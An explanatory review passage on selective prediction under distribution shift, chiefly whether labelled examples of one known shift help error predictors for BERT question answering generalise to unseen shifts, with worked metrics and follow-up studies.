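# Learning from one known distribution shift to handle unseen ones: when a few labelled out-of-distribution examples help and when they do not

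## Known shifts, unseen shifts and what counts as transfer

Developers normally test a machine-learning model on new data of the same sort it was trained on, but once in use the model also receives other sorts of data. A hospital buys a different scanner, a self-driving car has to drive in snow for the first time, or users ask a question-answering system about subjects its training set didn't cover. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. Models tend to make more mistakes under shift, often with high confidence, so much research aims to make them more accurate on unfamiliar data or to detect when their answers are unreliable.

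Developers usually know something about the distribution shifts their model will face. Often they have a few labelled examples of one kind of shift, because they anticipated it or because it has already caused problems. They hope that learning from these examples will also help with shifts that nobody foresaw. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what one means by "help" and "unseen".

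Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about encyclopaedia articles. These questions are the model's source distribution, also called in-distribution data. The developer also has a couple of thousand questions about news reports, with correct answers. News is a known shift, meaning a distribution that differs from the source and from which the developer has some examples. Papers call this "known OOD", for out-of-distribution. After release, users ask trivia questions attached to snippets of web pages, which the developer never used in training or tuning. Trivia is the unseen shift, or "unknown OOD". Whether a shift is known or unseen depends on which examples the developer has, not on the questions themselves. If the developer had collected trivia and no news, trivia would be the known shift and news the unseen one.

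Few deployed systems receive only foreign inputs. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, therefore described the test data as a mixture, which in the present notation reads

p_test = α·p_source + (1−α)·q_unseen

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of test inputs that come from the source. With α = ½, half the test questions are encyclopaedia questions and half are trivia. The known shift does not appear in the formula. It plays its part earlier, in training or tuning, and then drops out.

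Mixing trivia and encyclopaedia questions in one test can make a model's overconfidence more harmful. Suppose the model overstates its confidence on every trivia question by the same amount. On a test made only of trivia, this does no harm to a system that answers its most confident questions first, because the order stays the same. In a mixed test, the inflated confidence moves trivia answers ahead of encyclopaedia answers that are more likely to be right.

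Shifts also differ in whether the model can be right at all. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system. At night, the system encounters familiar categories of object that look different from their daytime versions. This is covariate shift, and the system can still be right because its task and labels still apply. If the system encounters a bicycle but has no category for bicycles, the shift is semantic. The input belongs to none of the model's classes, so every answer is wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift statistically, as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged.

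The boundary of the source distribution is less clear than this suggests. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs step by step and asked at which step they leave the source distribution, and whether the palest picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Neither question has a principled answer. The trivia questions are easier to classify because they have right answers, and the model will sometimes answer them correctly.

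### Predicting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Someone deciding when to distrust a model may want an error predictor or an OOD detector. An error predictor, which some papers call a calibrator, is a second, usually small, model trained to predict whether the main model's answer is correct. An OOD detector is a score that separates source inputs from all others, whether or not the main model answers them correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, complain that much of the literature on OOD detection states error prediction as its goal but then measures OOD detection.

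An OOD detector and an error predictor should give different results when a model correctly answers a trivia question unlike anything in its training set. The OOD detector should flag the question because it did not come from the source distribution, but the error predictor should let it through because the answer is correct. If the developer has set the system to withhold an answer whenever the OOD detector flags a question, the user won't see that correct answer.

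The reverse case is more dangerous. If the model gets an ordinary encyclopaedia question wrong, perhaps because the passage is ambiguous, even a perfect OOD detector lets the wrong answer through, because the question is in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues point out that semantic shift removes the first kind of disagreement, since no answer to a novel class can be correct, but not this one.

Every test example has an outlier label, which depends on where the example came from, and a failure label, which depends on whether the model being tested got it wrong. Replacing the model can therefore change only the failure label.

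Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best possible rejection rule for each job, and the two rules have little in common. To avoid errors on source data, the system should reject an input x when

1 − max_y P_in(y | x)

exceeds a constant, in other words when even the likeliest label is not very likely. To catch outliers, it should reject x when

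P_out(x) / P_in(x)

exceeds a constant, in other words when x is much more common among outliers than in the source. Outliers do not enter the first rule. Nobody can compute the second without P_out, and for an unseen shift nobody has P_out. A developer who fills the gap with the known shift obtains the ratio for news against encyclopaedia, and must hope that trivia questions get a high ratio too.

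In practice, both rules often use the same easily computed number. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The highest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MaxProb or MSP in papers), is the default confidence score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it measures something somewhat different from what an OOD detector needs, because a classifier can be unsure which of two labels fits a source image and quite sure of its label for a foreign one.

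### The measures, on ten examples

Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers. Risk, or selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table below lists ten invented test questions, five from the source and five from an unseen shift, in order of the model's confidence. The last two columns give coverage and risk when the threshold is set at each row's score.

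| Confidence | Origin | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | source | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.94 | unseen | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 0.90 | source | right | 30% | 33.3% |
| 0.86 | source | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.79 | unseen | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.73 | source | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.64 | source | wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 0.52 | unseen | wrong | 80% | 37.5% |
| 0.41 | unseen | right | 90% | 33.3% |
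| 0.30 | unseen | wrong | 100% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.70, the system answers six questions and gets one wrong, so its coverage is 60% and its risk is 16.7%. If the developer requires at least 80% accuracy, 60% is the highest coverage available, because every lower threshold gives a risk above 20%. Papers report this 60% as coverage at 80% accuracy.

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it sums up all thresholds at once. For ten examples the area is the average of the ten risks, here 0.284. Lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give it a concrete reading: it is the risk to expect if somebody picks the target coverage at random. Zero is out of reach, since the model has four wrong answers and must give them all at full coverage. The best ordering, with the six right answers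 first, has an area of 0.113. A random ordering averages 0.40. (Papers sometimes write plain "AUC" for this area, which invites confusion with the AUROC below, where higher is better.)

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the table, the single error at 0.94 accounts for 0.193 of the 0.284. The paper's alternative counts the wrong answers at each threshold and divides by all ten inputs instead of the number answered. The average is then 0.17, of which the same error accounts for 0.09.

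For OOD detection, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random source input, and 50% is chance. Here, lower confidence means a higher outlier score. The table contains 25 pairs of one outlier and one source question, and the outlier has the lower confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 76%. AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence in 17, so this AUROC is 71%. A paper that reports AUROC should say which of the two it means.

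Detection papers also report a stricter figure, the false positive rate at 95% detection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then count false alarms among source inputs. With the table's five outliers, the detector has to catch all five, so it must flag every score of 0.94 or below. That includes four of the five source questions, a rate of 80%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, instead set the threshold to accept 95% of source inputs, then count the outliers that are also accepted. In the table, that is two out of five, or 40%. The two measures have similar names but give different results on the same scores.

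To see how far the two jobs differ on these ten questions, we can compare a perfect OOD detector, which puts all five source questions first, with a perfect error predictor, which puts all six right answers first. Both otherwise keep the old order.

| Ordering | AUROC, outliers | AUROC, errors | Area under risk-coverage curve | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 76% | 71% | 0.284 | 60% |
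| Perfect OOD detector | 100% | 79% | 0.193 | 50% |
| Perfect error predictor | 84% | 100% | 0.113 | 70% |

Perfectly detecting unfamiliar questions improves the area under the curve, but the system answers fewer questions at 80% accuracy than it did using the model's raw confidence.

All these measures use the scores only for their order, so halving every confidence in the first table would change none of them. Risk depends on α because the model does worse on the unseen questions, so risks measured on different mixtures are not comparable. AUROC for outliers does not depend on α.

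### Where the known examples go

The developer with two thousand news questions can use them to adjust the model, a confidence procedure, or the constants of a detector.

The obvious choice is to add the news questions to the training data and retrain the model, which may make it more accurate on news and perhaps on trivia. Retraining also changes the model's answers, and therefore which of them are wrong. Under semantic shift there is no right answer to teach, so training usually pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all its classes. Outlier exposure does this with a large auxiliary dataset unrelated to the task, rather than a few examples of one foreseen shift.

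Training a confidence procedure does not change the model. The developer runs the trained model on the news questions and on source questions held out of its training, then marks each answer right or wrong. These marks are the labels for training an error predictor, whose inputs can be as simple as the model's top few probabilities and the passage length. The predictor estimates the chance that an answer is right, and this estimate replaces the old confidence score. The source questions must be held out because a model's accuracy on its training questions overstates its accuracy on new ones.

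Tuning needs the least data. Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, has two constants besides its threshold. The temperature divides the model's raw scores before the softmax. The other constant sets the size of a small change to the image's pixels that raises the top probability, typically by more for source images than for foreign ones. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes, and kept the pair with which ODIN accepted the fewest outliers.

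Retraining on answerable questions and training an error predictor both require the correct answers. Tuning a detector requires knowing only that the examples are out-of-distribution. The risk of memorizing the known shift probably also differs, since a large network can store far more about news than two constants can.

### The criterion

Transfer means a gain on a shift that was absent from both training and tuning, measured against a baseline that used no known-shift data.

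"Wholly absent" means that the test must hold out a whole dataset, not just fresh samples of the known shift. If the developer trains on 1,600 news questions and tests on 400 others, a good result shows only that the method learned to handle news questions. ODIN's main experiments don't meet this standard because, for each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues chose the constants on 1,000 images and tested on the rest. They discuss the choice of tuning set in an appendix, but their main comparison covers shifts they had already used for tuning. Picking the better of two methods by its score on trivia is also tuning on trivia, even if no trivia question was used in training. Hendrycks and colleagues guarded against this by setting their main constant on separate validation distributions.

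The baseline needs as much care. An error predictor trained on source and news questions may beat the maximum softmax probability merely because it uses more information than one number, so it should be compared with an error predictor trained on the same number of examples, all from the source. The main model should also stay the same throughout, which *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) requires for any comparison of confidence scores. If the right answer at 0.41 among the ten questions became wrong, the model would be worse, yet its AUROC for errors would rise from 71% to 84%, because the new mistake has a low score and is easy to spot. The area under the risk-coverage curve correctly worsens, rising from 0.284 to 0.306. When a method retrains the model, the area is therefore the safer measure, with accuracy reported beside it.

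Domain adaptation, a neighbouring field, addresses an easier problem because the developer has data from the target itself, such as a set of unlabelled trivia questions or a few with answers, and adjusts the model to fit. This is sensible when target data is available. But if a model improves on trivia after being adapted using trivia questions, that is no evidence that news examples alone would have been enough.

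## An error predictor trained on one known shift

The encyclopaedia, news and trivia questions used as examples so far come from experiments by Kamath and colleagues, who were, to their knowledge, the first to study selective prediction under distribution shift in language processing. They proposed leaving the question-answering model unchanged and using the known shift to train an error predictor, hoping it would also help on other shifts.

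They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to answer questions from SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset). Each SQuAD question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the model answers by picking out a stretch of it. An answer counts as right only if it exactly matches an accepted one. Five other datasets have the same format but take their passages and questions from other sources. Kamath (2020), in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, describes them as follows. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

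| Dataset | Passages | Who wrote the questions | Average passage length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (source) | Wikipedia paragraphs | crowdworkers who could see the passage | 137 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia paragraphs, including lists and tables | people searching Google | 153 |
| HotpotQA | two linked Wikipedia paragraphs | crowdworkers told to write questions that need both | 232 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | crowdworkers who saw only the headline and summary | 599 |
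| SearchQA | web snippets found by Google | writers of the quiz show Jeopardy! | 749 |
| TriviaQA | web snippets found by Bing | trivia and quiz-league websites | 784 |

Each of the five served as the known shift, with each of the other four as the unseen one. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are averages over all 20 pairs.

### The procedure

For each pair, the experiment ran as follows.

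1. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD, going through the training data twice, and did not change it afterwards.
2. They took 2,000 questions from the known shift and 2,000 SQuAD questions that BERT had not seen in training. BERT answered all 4,000, and they marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They described each answered question by seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer and BERT's five highest probabilities.
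4. They trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, to predict the marks from the seven numbers. It learned from 1,600 questions of each kind, and the other 400 of each kind served to choose its settings.
5. They tested on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from the unseen shift. The forest's estimate served as the confidence score.

The forest's inputs don't include any words from the question or the passage. It also doesn't require access to BERT's internals, so a developer could build one for a model available only through an online interface, as long as the interface returned probabilities.

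As the baseline that a claim of transfer needs, Kamath and colleagues trained a second error predictor on SQuAD questions alone, with 3,200 for training and 800 for choosing settings. In each pair the unseen dataset played no part in training or tuning. (Every dataset was the known shift in some of the pairs, so the choice of the seven numbers may owe something to all five.)

### How much the known shift contributed

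The table gives the results, with areas under the risk-coverage curve multiplied by 100. Its lower half covers test-time dropout, explained below.

| Confidence score | Known-shift data used for | Area (lower is better) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | nothing | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | retraining BERT | 19.61 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
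| Error predictor | nothing | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor | training the predictor | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout average | nothing | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Dropout average | retraining BERT | 17.72 | 59.6% | 30.4% |
| Error predictor with dropout | nothing | 17.84 | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Error predictor with dropout | training the predictor | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ordering of BERT's answers | – | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

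When the system uses BERT's maximum softmax probability to decide which questions to answer, it can answer 48.2% of the test questions with 80% accuracy. The error predictor trained on source data and the known shift raises this to 56.1%, a gain of 7.8 points, or about 630 more answers in a test of 8,000 questions. A predictor trained only on SQuAD, the source data, reaches 53.7%, so about 5.4 of the 7.8 points come from having an error predictor at all. The known shift adds the other 2.4 points, or about 190 answers.

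The study's abstract compares 56% with 48%, so someone who reads only the abstract could credit the known shift with all 8 points, when it contributed 2.4. That gain still counts as transfer under the strict definition, but it is hard to tell how stable it is. Kamath and colleagues report a confidence interval for the predictor's advantage over retraining (1.01 to 1.69 points of area), but none for its advantage over the predictor trained on SQuAD alone. The 20 pairs also come from only five datasets.

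The known shift contributes even less when dropout is used. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network, normally only during training. Kamath and colleagues left it on at test time and ran BERT 30 times on each question, which gave slightly different probabilities each time. Using the average probability of the chosen answer to decide which questions to answer gives 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, without an error predictor or known-shift data. That is more than the ordinary error predictor achieves with the known shift. When the predictor is given the dropout averages and how much the 30 runs disagree, the known shift adds 1.6 points of coverage at 80% accuracy and 0.7 at 90%. So dropout and the known shift seem partly to correct the same fault. Dropout needs 30 runs per question and access to the network itself, but a developer who can meet those requirements should probably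 try it before collecting shifted data.

All of these scores are far from a perfect ordering. BERT answers 59.9% of the mixed questions correctly. Even a perfect ordering therefore reaches 80% accuracy at a coverage of at most 59.9/0.8, or 74.9%. The thesis also derives the smallest possible area. If the model gets a share R of the test wrong, a perfect ordering has no risk up to a coverage of 1−R. At a higher coverage x, the risk is (x − (1−R))/x, and the area under the whole curve is

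R + (1−R)·ln(1−R).

The error rate is 35% when TriviaQA is the unseen half of the test and 51% when SearchQA is, which gives limits of 7.1 and 15.7 on the area. The average limit over the five datasets is the 9.64 in the table. Without dropout, the error predictor with known-shift data closes about a fifth of the gap between the area from BERT's own confidence and that average limit.

### Retraining BERT on the known examples

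Retraining BERT with the 2,000 known questions added to its training data raised coverage less, to 51.8%. The error predictor also did better than retraining for every amount of known-shift data that Kamath and colleagues tried. The next table gives the retrained models' accuracy, in per cent, when they answer every question. Each row is a test dataset and each column is a choice of training data. Brackets mark results where the test dataset is the one that was added to the training data.

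| Tested on | SQuAD alone | Natural Questions added | HotpotQA added | NewsQA added | SearchQA added | TriviaQA added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 42.8 | (54.9) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| HotpotQA | 44.9 | 44.4 | (53.6) | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| NewsQA | 40.5 | 40.9 | 39.9 | (44.0) | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| SearchQA | 18.0 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 20.4 | (59.8) | 25.2 |
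| TriviaQA | 48.4 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 56.6 | (50.5) |

After retraining, accuracy on unseen shifts rose in 13 of the 20 pairs, with an average gain of 2.5 points across all 20. That is small next to the average gain of 13.6 points on the dataset used for retraining, but Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that retraining generally does not improve accuracy on unseen shifts still seems too harsh.

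Whether accuracy rose depended more on the test dataset than on the known shift. With every known shift, accuracy rose on Natural Questions, SearchQA and TriviaQA and fell slightly on HotpotQA. Training on 2,000 SearchQA questions improved accuracy on TriviaQA by 8 points, while training on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA itself improved it by only 2.

The advantage of error prediction over retraining, 56.1% against 51.8%, also depends partly on how the retrained model's answers were ranked. Kamath and colleagues ranked them by maximum softmax probability, the weak confidence score that the error predictor was built to replace. When they are ranked by dropout averages instead, the retrained model comes within half a point of the best error predictor at 80% accuracy, but stays well behind at 90%. A developer could also split the known examples, retraining on some and training an error predictor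 on the others, though the study did not test this.

### Why the predictor might carry over

Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to BERT's overconfidence on questions from outside SQuAD. Concluding from this that marked answers about news should help with trivia requires an argument like the following. They explicitly state only its first premise.

1. BERT is more overconfident on shifted questions than on source questions.
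2. The overconfidence takes a similar form on different shifts.
3. The seven numbers are enough to recognize it.
4. So a predictor that has learned to discount BERT's confidence on one shift will discount it correctly on another.

BERT is underconfident on SQuAD, its source dataset, and overconfident on the other datasets. When it gives its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer is right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the others. Part of this difference comes from the marking, because SQuAD's test questions have several accepted answers while its training questions have only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer in testing too, BERT's probabilities became accurate on SQuAD but remained too high on the other datasets.

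Recalibration methods such as Platt scaling, the standard remedy for overconfidence, do not work here because they pass every score through one rising curve, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. To fix the order, the developer would need one curve for SQuAD questions and another for the rest. Kamath points out that this is impossible when nobody knows where a test question came from. The error predictor can avoid this problem if its other inputs, such as passage length, carry some information about the question's source.

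**Similarity between shifts.** For each of the 20 pairs of shifts, Kamath and colleagues also measured how much the predictor closed the gap between BERT's own ordering and a perfect one. The predictor beat the maximum softmax probability in every pair, and by more when the two shifts were alike. Training on TriviaQA helped most with SearchQA, and vice versa; both use web snippets. Training on NewsQA helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, which they attribute to its unusual questions that need facts from two paragraphs.

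This is good evidence that the form of the overconfidence varies. It is weaker evidence that training on a known shift never does harm, because the comparison is with the maximum softmax probability, not with the predictor trained on SQuAD alone. The average gain over that predictor is 2.4 points, but some pairs could easily have done worse.

On HotpotQA, a model can also be right for reasons that would not apply to other questions. Kamath and colleagues trained a predictor with NewsQA as the known shift, tested it on HotpotQA and read 100 right answers that had received low scores. In 65 of them, the right answer was the only text in the passage that plausibly fit the question. If a question asks for a length and the passage mentions only one, the model can get it right without combining any facts. A low score is defensible in such cases, even though it reduces coverage. Some of the apparent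 overconfidence is also doubtful, because of 100 high-scoring answers marked wrong, 34 were acceptable alternatives or differed trivially from the official answer. With TriviaQA as the unseen shift, the figure was 62.

Some signs of error may reverse from one shift to another. Kamath and colleagues tried adding question length to the predictor's inputs and dropped it when it did not help. They suspect that long SQuAD questions are easier because they have more words to match against the passage, while long HotpotQA questions may join two conditions that BERT cannot handle together.

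Kamath and colleagues also replaced the known examples with examples of the test shift itself, and the results can help estimate how much the shifts share. The ranking of the two approaches reversed. Retraining BERT and using its maximum softmax probability gave an area of 16.35, while the error predictor gave 17.87. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Use of the examples | Area with no shifted examples | With a different shift | With the test shift itself | Share of the gain kept on a different shift |
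|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining BERT | 20.54 | 19.61 | 16.35 | 22% |
| Training the error predictor | 19.27 | 18.47 | 17.87 | 57% |

Retraining gains much more from shifted examples than the error predictor does, but it loses most of that gain when the test shift is a different one. More of what the error predictor learns from them applies to several shifts. If a developer expects users' inputs to show the known shift, retraining is the better use of the examples. For unforeseen shifts the error predictor is the better choice, at least on these datasets. Work on other tasks supports this only with qualifications. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021), for example, reports that an error predictor trained on one domain can transfer to another "in some cases".

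**The seven numbers.** To find out which inputs matter, Kamath and colleagues removed them in turn and retrained the predictor.

| Inputs | Area | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Without the highest probability | 18.61 | 55.5% | 29.3% |
| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3% | 26.7% |
| Without any probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6% | 0.1% |
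| Without answer length | 18.60 | 55.7% | 29.3% |
| Without passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% | 24.2% |

BERT's probabilities are indispensable as a group, but the highest one can be left out, presumably because the next four are enough to estimate it well. Passage length is the most valuable single input. Removing it lowers coverage at 80% accuracy by 4.3 points, which is more than the predictor gains from training on the known shift as well as SQuAD.

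Passage length could explain why the known shift helps, because decision trees cannot extrapolate. A forest's estimate stops changing with passage length beyond the longest passages in its training data, so a forest trained on SQuAD treats a TriviaQA passage of 784 tokens like one of SQuAD's longest paragraphs. Adding NewsQA gives the forest examples with passages of 600 tokens. This explanation also fits the results for the separate pairs. NewsQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA, which help one another, are the three datasets with long passages, while HotpotQA's passages are much closer in length to SQuAD's. Kamath and colleagues' explanation, based on the type of passage and question, fits the same results, and five datasets are too few to choose between the two.

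*Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (2021) gave the error predictor richer inputs and tested it on adversarial and unanswerable questions. The predictor's accuracy improved by 5 to 10% when its training and test questions came from the same dataset, but by less when they came from different datasets.

### Predicting errors or recognizing datasets

Passage length could help predict errors in two ways. A longer passage contains more stretches of text that could be mistaken for the answer, so length may itself cause errors. Length also helps identify which dataset a question comes from, and BERT answers 81% of SQuAD questions correctly but only 39%, on average, of questions from the other datasets. A predictor could therefore improve on BERT's confidence just by recognizing questions from outside SQuAD and lowering their scores, even if it couldn't distinguish the right answers to those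 questions from the wrong ones.

Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions in the error predictor's training data and test data together. The predictor beat the maximum softmax probability only when SQuAD questions were mixed with questions from shifted datasets. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all from shifted datasets, it did about as well as the maximum softmax probability. So, on average across the datasets, a predictor trained only on news questions ranks trivia answers hardly any better than BERT's maximum softmax probability does. In a mixture, the predictor can place trivia answers more sensibly among the encyclopaedia answers.

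The questions that the system answers at 80% accuracy support the same conclusion. 62% of them come from SQuAD when the system uses BERT's own confidence, and 68% when it uses the error predictor. Multiplying these shares by the average coverage gives roughly the following counts for a test of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 unseen ones.

| Confidence score | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on those | Unseen questions answered | Accuracy on those |
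|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2,380 | 92% | 1,480 | 58% |
| Error predictor with known shift | 3,030 | 89% | 1,450 | 60% |

With the predictor, the system answers about 650 more SQuAD questions and slightly fewer unseen ones. This may disappoint a developer who hoped to serve people asking trivia questions, since they get no more answers than before and those answers are only a little more accurate. The benefit goes to people asking ordinary questions, because the system no longer has to decline so many of them to make up for confident mistakes on other questions.

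Kamath and colleagues tested whether recognizing the dataset would be enough. They trained the same kind of random forest, on the same questions and seven numbers, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used its estimate as the confidence score. This OOD detector reached only 37.9% coverage at 80% accuracy, far below the 48.2% from BERT's own confidence, and its area was 24.23. They conclude that it cannot pick out the shifted questions that BERT gets right.

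That rules out OOD detection as a replacement for error prediction here, but it doesn't tell us what the error predictor has learned. Any score based purely on origin would do badly in this test, even a perfect one. Suppose a detector put every SQuAD question ahead of every unseen question and left each group in random order. With an error rate of a on SQuAD and b on the unseen shift, the area would be

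(a + b)/2 − (b − a)·ln(2)/2.

BERT's error rates are 0.19 and 0.61, so the area is 0.255, or 25.5 on the scale used above. The real detector scored better than that, but it ignores BERT's confidence in each answer. The error predictor has BERT's probabilities and could combine them with lower confidence on passages that look out-of-distribution.

One could test whether the error predictor does more than recognize the dataset by giving a system the true source of each question and recalibrating BERT's top probability separately for SQuAD and for the known shift. If this system did as well as the error predictor on the unseen shift, recognizing the dataset would be enough to explain the predictor's performance. Kamath and colleagues did not report such a test. Image detectors fitted to one set of outliers may also only be recognizing that set.

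For a developer, the dangerous errors are those on questions that look familiar. SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, adds questions that closely resemble the ordinary ones but that the passage does not answer. A model trained on the original version gets all of them wrong. Kamath and colleagues tried labelling a question unanswerable when the confidence score was low, with the threshold chosen to give the best result on this dataset. The error predictor scored 54.0%, the maximum softmax probability 53.1%, and a baseline that always picks the most common choice 48.9%. The predictor had not seen any unanswerable questions in training, so the result does not prove that it detects errors by how unfamiliar a question looks. But training on a known shift gave it almost no protection against errors on these familiar-looking questions.

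## Error predictors on other tasks and on large language models

Kamath and colleagues tested one model on one task, picking answers out of a passage. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested the same kind of error predictor on question answering and two other tasks. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In duplicate detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Varshney and colleagues used 17 datasets across the three tasks and concluded that no method consistently and considerably beats the maximum softmax probability.

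Varshney and colleagues ran a different experiment from the 2020 one, so their result is not a failure to reproduce it. They trained all their error predictors only on held-out examples from the source, so the study can't show whether adding examples from a known shift would have helped. It tests the source-only baseline from 2020 on more tasks.

The table shows areas under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100. In each cell, the first figure is for the maximum softmax probability and the second is for a random forest like the one from 2020. The adversarial datasets contain examples designed to mislead models.

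| Source dataset | Task | On the source | On shifted datasets | On adversarial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | inference | 2.78 → 2.57 | 23.34 → 22.47 | 32.40 → 33.00 |
| MNLI | inference | 5.47 → 5.16 | 16.48 → 14.16 | 28.39 → 29.57 |
| DNLI | inference | 7.36 → 3.88 | 53.59 → 52.35 | 51.85 → 52.91 |
| QQP | duplicates | 2.00 → 2.04 | 31.72 → 31.09 | 60.90 → 61.22 |
| MRPC | duplicates | 6.13 → 6.17 | 40.46 → 39.82 | 63.88 → 64.99 |
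| SQuAD | question answering | 6.71 → 6.15 | 46.73 → 45.93 | 33.69 → 33.27 |

On shifted datasets, the forest did better with all six sources, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, about as much as the source-only predictor gained in 2020. One would expect small gains like these from the 2020 results, because the tests contained no source questions. On adversarial datasets, the forest did worse with five of the six sources. Varshney and colleagues write that every method did worse there, but their own figures for question answering contradict this.

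On DNLI, the source dataset, the forest nearly halved the area because Varshney and colleagues had given it the model's predicted label as an input. The model is right 94% of the time on DNLI when it answers "entailment" and 91% when it answers "contradiction", but only 76% when it answers "neutral", so the forest learned to rate neutral answers as more likely to be wrong. The same forest improved the area by barely 2% on other inference datasets, so most of what it had learned was specific to DNLI.

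Varshney and colleagues also replaced the forest with a second BERT that predicts errors from the whole input text. With SQuAD as the source, its area was 14.72 on SQuAD and 60.31 on the shifted datasets, far worse than using no predictor. They suspect that the internal representations of right and wrong cases hardly differ. Later work on larger models found that these representations differ a good deal, though in ways that vary between datasets.

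### Shifts made by altering the source

A developer without any examples of a shift can manufacture some. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, trained a selector, a small network that accepts or rejects another model's predictions, on artificially altered copies of the source data. They were after accurate probabilities, even where the outcome itself is uncertain. Suppose a model gives some patients a 30% risk of lung cancer. Among those whose predictions the selector accepts, about 30% should develop it. With f for the model, g for the selector and Y for the outcome, the requirement is

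E[Y | f(X) = α, g(X) = 1] = α

for every probability α that the model gives to an accepted input.

The selector's inputs are the model's probabilities, its predicted class and four measures of how unusual the example is compared with the training data. At each training step, Fisch and colleagues draw a batch of random alterations, apply each to the training data and adjust the selector to reduce its loss on the altered sets, or only on the worst of them. The loss is high when the selector accepts two examples on which the model has similar confidence and both confidences are far from the true outcomes.

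Two of the three tests used photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur. These corruptions did not appear in training, which used alterations such as rotation and changes of contrast, but they were still synthetic. The third test used a real shift. Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on 6,282 lung scans from a trial with 33 hospitals, imitating shifts by changing the weight given to each hospital. They then tested it on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, which differed from the training scans in demographics and type of scan.

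Calibration error fell on all three tasks, typically by 18 to 25% relative to simple rules such as rejecting the least confident predictions. The gains were clearest on the photographs. Fisch and colleagues suspect that reweighting hospitals only weakly simulates a new hospital.

For the photographs, they also trained a selector on unaltered source data to isolate the contribution of the shifted examples. That selector improved calibration moderately, and the alterations added a considerably larger improvement. So artificially shifted data did help with shifts of another kind here. But better calibration doesn't necessarily mean that the accepted answers contain fewer mistakes, because a selector can achieve it by accepting cases in which the model correctly reports a 50% chance of being right.

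### Probing a language model or fine-tuning it

BERT was trained to answer questions on one dataset, so any other dataset was a shift. A large language model is trained on so much text that nobody can say exactly where its source distribution ends. Its error predictor's training data is easier to identify, because it consists of graded answers to questions from particular datasets. For large language models, an unseen shift here therefore means a dataset with no graded answers in the error predictor's training data.

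The simplest error predictor needs no training. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was correct and offered the options (a) yes and (b) no. The confidence score is

P(a) / (P(a) + P(b)).

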